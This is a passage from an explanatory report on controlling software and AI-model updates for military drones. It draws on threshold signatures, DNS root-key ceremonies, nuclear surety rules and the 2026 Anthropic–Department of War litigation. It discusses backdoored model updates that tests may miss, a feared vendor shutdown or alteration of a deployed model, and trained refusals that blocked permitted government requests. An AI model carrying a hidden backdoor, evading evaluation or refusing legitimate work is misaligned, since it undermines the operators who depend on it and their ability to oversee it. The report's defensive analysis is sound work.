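The holders still need a way to sign without assembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies one such method but leaves dealerless key generation to other specifications.

FROST produces a Schnorr signature, a common type. Let s be the secret key, G a fixed starting value that everyone knows, and Y = s·G the public key. The multiplication is of a special kind that nobody can practically reverse, so Y does not reveal s. A single signer picks a fresh random number r, computes R = r·G and c = H(R, Y, message), and then

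z = r + c × s

The signature is the pair (R, z). The drone accepts it if z·G = R + c·Y.

With FROST, several holders build the same pair together. In the first round, each participating holder i picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, keeps them secret, and sends dᵢ·G and eᵢ·G to a coordinator. In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of these values. From them each holder calculates R, c and a number ρᵢ, a hash that depends on the message and the list. The holder then returns

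zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ × eᵢ + λᵢ × sᵢ × c

where sᵢ is the holder's share and λᵢ is the multiplier that recovers the key from the shares. In the small example, λ is 2 for A and −1 for B. The coordinator adds up the zᵢ to get z.

Suppose c is 5. A's share contributes 2 × 11 × 5 = 6 and B's contributes −1 × 2 × 5 = 3 (mod 13). The total is 9, which equals 5 × 7 (mod 13), so the shares have the same effect as the key although nobody has assembled it. The random numbers hide the 6 and the 3 from the coordinator, who could otherwise calculate the shares from them. The factor ρᵢ ties each contribution to one message and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could forge a signature by combining contributions from them.

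Each signature needs new random numbers. Some ordinary signing software computes r from the key and the message, so signing the same file twice gives the same r. IRTF's *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (2022), an earlier draft, warns that doing this in threshold signing would let a single malicious participant recover the key. The participant could request a second signature on the same file but change their own first-round values. The honest holder would then use the same random number with a different c, and subtracting one answer from the other would reveal that holder's share.

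According to the explainer *FROST Threshold Signatures*, the resulting signature is indistinguishable from a regular Schnorr signature. If a holder drops out between the rounds, the coordinator has to start again with another holder. A malicious coordinator can waste everyone's time by forcing restarts but can't produce a signature alone.

### How many approvals to require

Requiring more approvals makes it harder to capture the scheme and easier to block it. Suppose five people hold shares and an attacker captures each of them independently with probability p = 0.1, by bribery, threats or theft. The attacker needs t of them, which happens with probability

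P(capture) = Σ C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from t to 5

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. Now suppose instead that each holder refuses to sign, or is ill or unreachable, with probability 0.1. Updates stop when fewer than t holders remain, so the sum is the same except that k starts at 6 − t.

| Approvals needed | Probability of capture | Probability that updates are blocked |
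|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring all five signatures makes capture extremely unlikely, but an urgent security fix would fail to go out about 40% of the time. Requiring three of five protects equally against capture and blocked fixes. Halden could also use different rules for different actions, since TUF sets the number of signatures separately for each role, and a mistaken change to the map files does less harm than one to the root keys.

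The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence matters much more. Suppose three of the five holders work for Halden and do whatever the company orders, and that an attacker or a government gets control of the company with probability 0.1. Halden's three shares are enough to sign and the other two are not, so the probability of capture is exactly 0.1, about 12 times the figure in the table. If the probability that Halden refuses to sign is also 0.1, so is the probability that updates are blocked. Both risks are the same as if the drones accepted a single key held by Halden.

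Spreading the holders over three organisations in groups of two, two and one does better. Any two organisations can then sign or block. If each organisation acts as one unit and fails with probability 0.1, both probabilities are 0.028, still more than three times the figure for five independent people.

A single order that reaches every holder is worse, because requiring more approvals then barely reduces the risk. If one government can compel all five holders and does so with probability 0.05, the probability of capture is about 0.058 when three of the five must approve and 0.050 when all five must. The same happens if all five keep their shares on the same model of device and someone finds a flaw in it.

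### A key ceremony for the internet's root key

Organisations have long held witnessed ceremonies for important keys. The best-documented ones protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into computer addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let resolvers, the servers that look up names, detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts from one key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA staff.

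The root key signs only a short list of keys. Verisign, a company that maintains the DNS root, holds the private keys for everyday signing and uses them to sign the root's contents. At each quarterly ceremony, the root key normally signs enough lists to last three months and can then go back into a safe. That would be impossible if it had to approve several content files a day, as CrowdStrike does.

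The key is stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate it. These officers are volunteers from the technical community who do not work for ICANN or Verisign. Seven other outsiders hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to restore it.

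With the probability of 0.1 from the earlier example, a three-of-seven threshold gives a probability of 0.026 for capture and 0.0002 for blocking, and a five-of-seven threshold swaps the two figures. Three of seven makes sense for routine signing, which cannot wait long, and five of seven for the backup key, which staff should need only after a disaster.

The complete root key exists inside the device and the officers' cards only unlock it, so this is not threshold signing, although it also requires several people. Anyone who could break into the device would not need the cards. The cards all use the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection depends on where the cards are kept.

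Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), one safe holds the signing device and another holds the officers' cards in separate deposit boxes. Different people know the two combinations. Opening a box takes the officer's key and a guard key that the ceremony administrator holds. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room. *KSK Management* (2020) adds that seismic sensors monitor the safe containing the device.

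The administrator follows a written script while internal and external witnesses watch. After three officers' cards have activated the device, the administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive, and the participants check that it is the file Verisign sent. A Verisign representative they know can read the file's hash aloud in the room or over a speakerphone. Alternatively, the signing software can check a cryptographic link to the previous request. The device then signs, the administrator copies the result to a drive, and the participants switch the device off.

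Outsiders can examine much of this afterwards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the computer's logs and a copy of its operating system for the ceremony of 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA (2026) reports that auditors have found no exceptions in 16 consecutive audits of the root key.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

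In February 2020 a safe at the other site, in El Segundo, California, would not open. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) reports that the lock accepted the right combination but the bolt did not move. Drilling the safe open took about 20 hours over two days. The ceremony was late, but users noticed nothing because existing signatures were still valid. A drone fleet waiting for an urgent fix would have had nothing similar to protect it during the delay.

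A few weeks later, the pandemic caused a more serious problem by preventing the officers from traveling. IANA's options included obtaining three officers' credentials in advance and drilling open their deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. Damas, one of the outside representatives, thought ICANN staff would most likely force the boxes open, possibly with a locksmith, while everyone else watched remotely.

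Four officers handed their credentials to ICANN staff. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that different employees received the credentials separately and that seven people would be in the facility, with a public video stream. Staff signed nine months of material instead of three to avoid needing another ceremony that year.

The rule requiring three officers formally remained in force, but employees of one organisation had all the credentials they needed to meet it. Davies reports that IANA had revised the document governing the ceremonies, so this did not break the rules. Auditors checking compliance with such a document could find no exception even though the independence between officers had temporarily disappeared.

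Nothing suggests that anyone misused the key. But the episode shows that the officers never had a firm veto, since IANA's staff control the secure rooms and could always have drilled the boxes. The officers mainly make it hard to use the key secretly. An army that wants outside holders to be able to block an update would have to let them keep their shares somewhere the army and Halden cannot enter.

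### Replacing the root key in October 2026

Replacing a key is harder than using it, because every machine that trusts the old key has to be updated to trust the new one. ICANN first replaced the root key in October 2018, a year late because data had shown that many operators were not ready. The second replacement took place on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

IANA had generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that the key would have outlived the supported life of the signing hardware. IANA then moved to another vendor's devices, generated the present key in April 2024, and published its public half in January 2025. Most resolvers add a new key automatically once they have seen it for 30 days with a valid signature from the old key.

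According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. The old key remains trusted until its revocation, due on 11 January 2027. At the November ceremony, staff also signed material for reversing the change in case it causes problems.

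A faulty key change can do damage quickly. In May 2026, many .de domain names stopped working for several hours after a routine key change at DENIC, the German registry. Patch Day Alert's *The .de outage was a TLD postmortem, not a patch you missed* (2026) summarises DENIC's explanation that three signing devices had generated three different keys but DENIC had published only one, so resolvers could not verify two thirds of the signatures. DENIC's monitoring detected the anomalies, but the alerts were not handled correctly.

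Drones in storage can miss a key change. One that used the DNS method and sat in a crate from 2024 until November 2026 would have missed the whole 21-month overlap and would trust only a key that no longer signs anything. TUF deals with this by requiring each new root file to have enough signatures from both the old and the new root holders. A drone coming out of storage can then work through the root files it missed, in order, until it reaches the current keys, provided that Halden has kept every file and nobody has stolen enough old keys to forge one.

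### Public logs and military secrecy

Even if a release needs several approvals, the key holders could secretly sign a special version for one unit's drones. The drones would accept it, and nobody else would know it existed. A transparency log is a public list of everything a group of signers has issued, built so that outsiders can detect any later deletion or change. Web browsers already use such logs to expose certificates issued for a website without its owner's knowledge. Sigstore, whose library signs AI models, also runs a public log of signatures.

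The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until one hash covers them all. With four updates whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, this is

top = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that the third update is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The drone computes h₃ from the file it received, combines the three hashes and compares the result with the top hash. For a log with a million entries, the proof contains only about 20 hashes, so it can travel with the update across an air gap. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

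If the drones refuse any update without such a proof, Halden can't give one unit a special version without leaving a public trace. This would expose the selective delivery that the Notepad++ attackers used, as long as somebody reads the log and asks about entries that don't match a known release. An update with a backdoor that goes to every customer, like the one in Orion, would look normal in the log. The log's operator could also show the drone a false log containing the special version. Designers counter this with independent witnesses who sign each new top hash after checking that it extends the last one, but the drone then depends on their independence.

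Armies have good reasons not to publish such a list. An enemy who saw four updates for an army's reconnaissance drones in a week could conclude that the army was preparing an operation or had found a serious flaw. An enemy who captured a drone could compare its software with the list and learn whether newer versions existed.

The army could hide some of this. The log could contain a hash of the file combined with a secret random number, instead of a hash of the file alone, so that nobody without the number could match an entry to a file. Adding entries once a day, with dummy entries on days without updates, would conceal the timing. Or the army could open the log only to a few inspectors with security clearance, perhaps from a court, a parliament and a second ministry. Each measure also reduces the number of people who could notice an improper update. With a closed log, protection depends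 on whether the inspectors are free to report what they find, which cryptography can't guarantee.

### What the security proofs assume

Cryptographers have proved that nobody with fewer than t shares can forge a FROST signature, provided that certain calculations are too hard for any computer and the hash function behaves like a random one. The evidence for both is good today. But a large quantum computer could do the calculations, so an army that expects to fly the same drones for 25 years should be able to change the signature method.

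The proof assumes that an attacker controls fewer than t holders, and that the honest holders' devices choose random numbers properly, keep the shares secret and never reuse a random number. If Halden supplies and maintains all five devices, a malicious update to them could copy every share. The update pipeline for the signing equipment therefore needs as much protection as the one for the drones.

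The proof also does not cover whether the holders understand what they are signing. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had altered the web page where the approvers reviewed a transfer, so the approvers saw a routine transaction but signed a different one. All the signatures were valid, and more approvers looking at the same page would not have helped.

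DNS ceremonies are less exposed to this problem because the file to be signed is short and has a fixed form. Software can check every field, and a person can read the file's hash aloud. But a matching hash confirms only that the file came from Verisign. If an intruder at Verisign had put a different key into the file, the participants would have had little chance of noticing.

A file of model weights is much harder to judge, because a holder can rarely rebuild it and tests can miss a backdoor. For Halden's vision model, a holder should at least compute the file's hash on a computer that Halden does not manage and confirm that it matches the hash of the file the army's testers examined.

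## Nuclear weapon software and the two-person rule

Cryptography can force an attacker to obtain several people's approval, but it cannot ensure that those people understand what they are approving. The US military has the same problem with nuclear weapons, because a bad software change could contribute to an unauthorised launch or detonation. It has detailed rules on who may change the software, who must check the change, and how many people must be present when somebody works on a weapon. Many of these rules are public, but outsiders know much less about how well people follow them.

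### Four standards and two people

Nuclear surety is the official name for the safety, security and control measures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards, which require measures to prevent:

- weapons from producing a nuclear explosion in an accident or after a crew jettisons them
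- anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders
- anyone or anything from doing so inadvertently, in normal conditions or credible abnormal ones
- unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon

The fourth standard now mentions digital means, whereas the previous version required only adequate security. The new wording takes effect only after the department and the armed services revise their detailed rules. The department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

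The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out a risk scale that covers lifetime probabilities from one in ten down to one in a trillion, and consequences up to a full nuclear detonation. A project has to calculate its risk only if it departs from a design rule. Decisions to accept the three highest levels of risk go through the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so an engineer or base commander cannot make them.

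The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present for a task, each able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. The 2024 instruction mentions two-person teams without defining them. A more specific U.S. Air Force instruction from 2013, since merged into a broader one, required units to mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody could work alone. Both team members needed certification under a personnel reliability programme, training in surety, and enough knowledge of the task to notice a mistake promptly.

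Threshold signing does not require key holders to have this knowledge. In missile launch centres, the equipment also enforces the two-person rule. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to Sigma 14, a class of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections, from serving on two-person teams that could get access to a weapon. Under a similar rule, the Halden engineers who know how to defeat the drones' safety limits could not load software onto the drones.

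### The path of a software change

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last revised in March 2026, describes the steps for changing, for example, the bomber software that passes the release command to a nuclear bomb. The programme manager first writes an impact statement. A certification team sends it to every organisation that might have to approve the change, including the Air Force Safety Center and the command that flies the bomber. If they find no effect on nuclear certification, the process ends there. Otherwise they agree on a plan listing the approvals the change needs.

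New software for a nuclear bomber can require five approvals before release. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center confirms that the aircraft and the weapon still work together, and the Safety Center certifies that the design is safe. An under secretary of defense approves the operating rules, and a technical office approves the written procedures. The command that flies the bomber certifies that its people can do the job. The head of the Nuclear Weapons Center then signs a summary letter, and the flying command authorises the release. The programme manager can then send the software to units, but only under a formal technical order.

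Units check the Master Nuclear Certification List to see which software, equipment and facilities they may use. An item marked "Design" has passed its technical checks but may not be used in nuclear operations until it is marked "Nuclear". The Air Force normally updates the list on the last working day of the month, and units must review the changes at least monthly. Allied countries that host US weapons cannot open the list and have to rely on a spreadsheet extract.

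Any later change that affects the certification goes back to the first step. This can apply even to ordinary support equipment. Under a companion set of U.S. Air Force criteria, the Safety Center must approve modifications that could affect such equipment's software, steering or brakes. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads, has its own surety programme. The department's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility".

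### Checks by people outside the developer's control

The U.S. Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) sets out the technical requirements. It concentrates on critical signals, which are the messages that authorise, arm, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again. Software that can affect these signals gets the strictest check.

| Check | Software it covers | Who carries it out | What they look for |
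|---|---|---|---|
| Regression testing | Updated software that should not affect critical signals but might disturb software that does | Usually the developer | Side effects |
| Technical evaluation (NSATE) | Targeting data, most navigation, much of the test equipment | An independent organisation | Failures to meet safety requirements |
| Cross-check analysis (NSCCA) | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal, and anything sharing its memory | An independent organisation | The same failures, plus sabotage and unintended actions |

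The independent organisation cannot belong to the same company as the developer. If both are government bodies, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. Developers may not hire a former checker to work on the software for at least three years, or for one release cycle if that is longer. The checkers keep their test methods secret, and their fault reports must not reveal which test found the fault. The checkers report suspected sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

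These rules make it harder for an insider to build a backdoor that passes the tests. They would also have helped CrowdStrike, whose checking program contained the same wrong number as the file it checked. The Air Force treats configuration and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates, so a file like CrowdStrike's would have had to pass the same tests as the main program.

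Finally, the checkers should rebuild the program from its source code, using copies of the compiler and other tools that they obtained themselves, and compare the result bit for bit with the developer's version. This kind of comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. To guard against a corrupted compiler, the developer must buy tools without letting the seller know they are for nuclear weapons, for example through a "blind buy".

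### Loading the software and arming the weapon

Encryption, digital signatures or similar methods must protect the approved software on its way to the weapon system. If the software travels on a write-once disc, the developer checks the disc against the original, using a different program from the one that wrote the disc. The weapon system treats a load as failed until it receives confirmation of success, and reports the result to the crew.

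The software must also resist accidental errors in memory. If it stored "safe" as 00000000 and "armed" as 00000001, a single flipped bit would change "safe" to "armed". The Air Force requires complex patterns that differ in many places, and a two-bit error must not turn one valid value into another. With 10110010 for "safe" and 01011100 for "armed", six particular bits would have to flip.

Pre-arming a weapon requires a special pattern called the unique signal. The software is not allowed to store this pattern in a directly usable form or assemble it before an operator acts. A malicious programmer therefore could not simply add an instruction to send a stored copy.

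Launching or releasing a weapon takes two distinct human actions, such as pre-arming it and then releasing it. A single action must be enough to cancel any time before then. Designers should also avoid any system that arms a weapon unless somebody intervenes. An army could apply the same principle to software updates by requiring several people to approve each one and allowing any of them to halt it. But a dishonest approver could then block urgent repairs, so the army would need a time limit on halts or a quick appeal.

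### Permissive action links

According to US Air Force doctrine, a permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon until they enter an authorised code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, when allied forces had close access to some of them. The lock separates possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, because troops guard the weapon while other people control the code.

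A vendor's remote lock on a drone creates a similar separation, except that a company has the role the US government has with its own weapons. Halden decides whether the army's drone works. That may suit Halden's home government, but the army would probably want to hold the codes itself.

The Air Force forbids the software around the lock from correcting a wrongly entered code, apart from standard mathematical error correction. If the software accepted an eight-digit code with one wrong digit, 73 codes would work instead of one, because there are 8 × 9 = 72 ways to get one digit wrong. The software must also overwrite the code in memory after sending it.

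A code lock protects a weapon only if the code is kept secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. In his account, commanders worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a code delaying an ordered one. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

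The public record doesn't settle which of the two accounts is right. Blair had worked with the system and gave specific details, including a checklist that told crews to make sure the dials were at zero. The Air Force could consult classified records but had an obvious interest in denying the story. The locks controlled missile launches and were not inside the warheads. Launch crews still had to follow the two-person rule, so even a code of zeros would not have let one officer launch missiles alone. If Blair is right, though, an organisation that disliked a safeguard defeated it without removing any equipment. An army could defeat threshold signing the same way by keeping all the key shares in one office.

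### Failures in practice

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. All were supposed to have dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight and flew to Louisiana the next day. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. Staff in the storage area had skipped a required check, and a member of the aircrew inspected only the missiles under one wing, all of which had dummy warheads.

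Several people handled the missiles at each stage, but they seem to have assumed that somebody earlier had checked them. If two people each miss one fault in ten, both will miss one in a hundred when they check independently, but one in ten when the second relies on the first. A valid signature on an update can also lead people to assume that somebody has already checked it, as the Orion case suggests.

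In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it. The two-person rule depends on colleagues reporting each other, which many of these officers had not done, though the cheating did not involve an attempt to misuse a weapon.

No US nuclear weapon has detonated without authorisation since 1945. After 81 years without an event, the 3/p rule used earlier for test groups gives a 95% upper bound on the annual risk of 3/81, or about one in 27. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that. It also isn't enough to separate the effects of the two-person rule, the coded locks, the software checks and luck, since the three safeguards were in use together for much of that time.

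Near misses can be more informative. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, several safety devices on one of its bombs failed or operated as if the crew had released the bomb. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such devices, later concluded that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Armies that use AI could learn from their own near misses by recording every bad update that one check missed and a later one caught.

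### The cost of frequent changes

Changing nuclear-certified software takes a lot of work. When developers modify certified software that affects critical signals, the independent team must analyse everything that connects to it, not only the changed lines. Moving the same program to a new processor or compiler also requires a fresh analysis. The Air Force refuses to certify partial releases on a promise to fix known faults later.

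Published figures for Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman III, do not show the cost of each software recertification. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated the programme's total cost at about $141 billion, 81% more than in 2020. It attributed most of the increase to the launch facilities and the conversion from the old missile, and gave no separate figure for certifying software. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, blamed earlier delays partly on staff shortages, slow security clearances and problems with classified computer systems. Those problems would also slow an independent software team.

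If an independent analysis takes six months and a new version arrives every month, six teams have to work at the same time, and users always receive software that is at least six months old. To meet the US Department of War's 30-day target for new AI models, the analysis would have to be much shorter or cover only a small part of the system.

The Air Force has chosen the second approach for nuclear weapons. For software that can affect critical signals, it bans continuous delivery, the practice of sending out small changes as soon as they pass automated tests. Other software in the same weapon system may change continuously if designers keep the two apart. The critical software has its own processor or protected memory. It may send status reports to the other software but may not accept data or commands from it. Automated regression tests run on every release. The Safety Center can still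 order a new analysis of unchanged critical software if enough has changed around it.

Even this arrangement is under pressure to move faster. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists met to rewrite the software manual, partly to give weapons programmes more flexibility. The division's head said it wanted to help systems reach users "without slowing you down".

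### Which rules would work for AI

The nuclear rules could apply almost unchanged to some of the software on Halden's drones. The code that keeps a drone inside a permitted area, carries out a recall order or decides whether to accept an update can be small and precisely specified. The army could change this code rarely and have an independent team rebuild and analyse it. Halden could then update the maps and the vision model every week without being able to alter the limits on where the drone flies.

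This separation fails if the drone attacks targets that its vision model selects. The critical software would then have to act on the output of a frequently changing model, an arrangement the Air Force forbids for nuclear weapons. Putting a person between the model and the critical software helps, but perhaps less than it seems. The Air Force exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification because an operator enters the targeting data and so supplies human intent. If an AI system suggested the target, the operator's approval would be worth little without an independent way to check the suggestion.

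The model itself cannot pass the nuclear software checks in any useful sense. The Air Force wants source code that an auditor can read, and recommends tests that run every statement to expose unused code. Halden could write a short, readable program to run the vision model, and a single photograph might exercise nearly all of it. But this would reveal almost nothing about how the model would handle the next photograph, because its behaviour depends on its weights.

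The army also cannot test every possible input to the drones' software. The Air Force does ask for exhaustive testing in one narrow case, a memory-management program that must work for every combination of addresses. But a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The army can test only a tiny sample of images and has to judge whether it resembles what the drones will see.

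The two-person rule works well for the parts of an AI system that people can read. A second qualified person can understand a change to a system prompt or detection threshold and reject it. Such a review might have prevented the unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025. The rule adds much less protection for a file of weights, because the second person can do little more than check the hash and the test results.

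A list of approved versions is easier to transfer to AI systems. The army could record the hashes of the weights, prompt, filters, thresholds and surrounding software as one approved combination, and have its drones refuse any other. The Air Force certifies nuclear critical software as a whole because parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The same reasoning applies to a model that passed its tests with one system prompt and then receives another. The army would have to control the list, because one that only Halden could edit would add little protection.

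Nuclear practice is a poor guide to what should happen when a check fails. A nuclear weapon spends almost its whole life unused, and the Air Force generally treats a failure to launch as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. Designers can therefore make the weapon's software stop whenever something looks wrong. If a reconnaissance drone stops over a battle, people may die, and an enemy could trigger the stop. For each function, the army would have to decide whether the safe response is to stop, return home or continue with the last approved version.

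These rules also do not protect against misuse by the leader who gives the orders. The president has sole authority over the use of US nuclear weapons, and the surety standards aim to prevent use without proper orders. Two technicians who watch each other can stop a rogue colleague, but their job is not to overrule a lawful chain of command. An army that copied the nuclear system would be much better protected against an insider at Halden, but not against a leader who controlled the army, its testers and the list of approved software.

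## The court record on who may update military AI

The US Air Force publishes many of its rules for changing nuclear weapon software, but the arrangements for AI models on classified networks are mostly secret. Some of these arrangements became public in 2026 through a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, and both sides had to tell judges who could change Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or switch it off once the military had it.

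### The dispute over permitted uses

The Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The fullest public account of these events is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court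 for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

### The department's changing account of the danger

The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic could reach a model on a network it does not run.

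Anthropic answered with a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector.

| Michael's fear | Ramasamy's answer | The department's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shuts Claude off during an operation | Anthropic has no kill switch and no access to a deployed model | Real-time access is not its "true concern" |
| Anthropic changes Claude while the military is using it | A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it | The same |
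| A new version contains a hidden flaw | The department and its cloud providers test and approve each version first | This became its main argument |

On 17 March, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions. Lin treated the change as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. Officials may also have learned how the system worked only after acting, since Lin found that the original assessment rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

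The department stopped claiming that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, which is better evidence than Ramasamy's declaration. Anthropic expected the designation to cost it billions of dollars in revenue, so it had a strong motive to describe its access as narrowly as possible. The department had the opposite motive and could inspect its own networks. Nobody cross-examined Ramasamy at a trial. Both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered it for the website Lawfare.

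### How a new version reaches a classified network

According to Ramasamy, Anthropic trains a new model and hands it to the department or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the department then test its security and evaluate it. Evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with set baselines and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their questions and requests but does not supervise them. The new model replaces the old one only after both the government and the cloud provider approve it.

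Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannread the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic made the same general claims to the appeals court in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

If this is accurate, the department and the cloud provider jointly hold update authority over Claude Gov. Anthropic decides what goes into a new version but cannot make anyone install it. It cannot disable an installed model remotely, though it could stop supplying new versions. It has much more control over its commercial models, as the June 2026 shutdown showed.

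Ramasamy's statement that Claude cannot be "updated" like ordinary software applies to the model's weights, but an administrator could change a system prompt or a threshold in minutes. The people who can make such changes on a classified network probably work for the department, the cloud provider or the integrator. The litigation produced little evidence about them because the dispute was about Anthropic.

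During the case, the department said it was working with cloud companies to prevent Anthropic from making changes unilaterally. If Ramasamy is right, this added a second barrier to such changes. It also made the department more dependent on the cloud companies, since a company that can block Anthropic's changes may be able to make changes itself. The contracts and technical settings that would show whether the cloud companies can do this are not public.

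### Whether the department's tests would find a backdoor

Lin accepted that the department tests each version extensively, including on the tasks it plans to use the model for. The department offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. It had also audited the Anthropic technology it already used and did not claim to have found anything wrong.

A court can accept evidence from tests because the other side did not contest it, but that does not make the tests reliable. In the laboratory experiments on hidden behaviour, testers who could only question a model often missed the behaviour. The department's evaluators may have better methods, but tests built from realistic prompts are much more likely to catch a model that has become generally worse than one that misbehaves only in a single rare situation.

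The department's fear of a poisoned update was therefore technically reasonable, but the risk was not specific to Anthropic. Any company that trains models for the military, or an insider at one, could plant a backdoor. The government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The department's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was trust. It cited the company's public criticism and a question an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic could not have enforced this technically, but an officer who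 respected the contract would still have had to wait for the company to answer.

Anthropic also influences Claude's behaviour through training. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case, in which the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. Refusals learned in training are part of the model's weights, so they remain when the model is moved across an air gap.

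### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond before acting. She rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

The law at issue in Judge Lin's court, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. It covers a system's design, production, distribution, installation, operation and maintenance, which include most of an update pipeline. Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. She noted that many of the department's technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. If that ability were enough, the department could call almost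 any of them an adversary.

Lin also found that the department had skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the secretary must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's notices did not discuss any. The department could have stopped buying from Anthropic under ordinary procurement rules. It also decides when to deploy each new model, so Lin did not consider a possible flaw in a future version an emergency. Her ruling does not require the department to use Claude.

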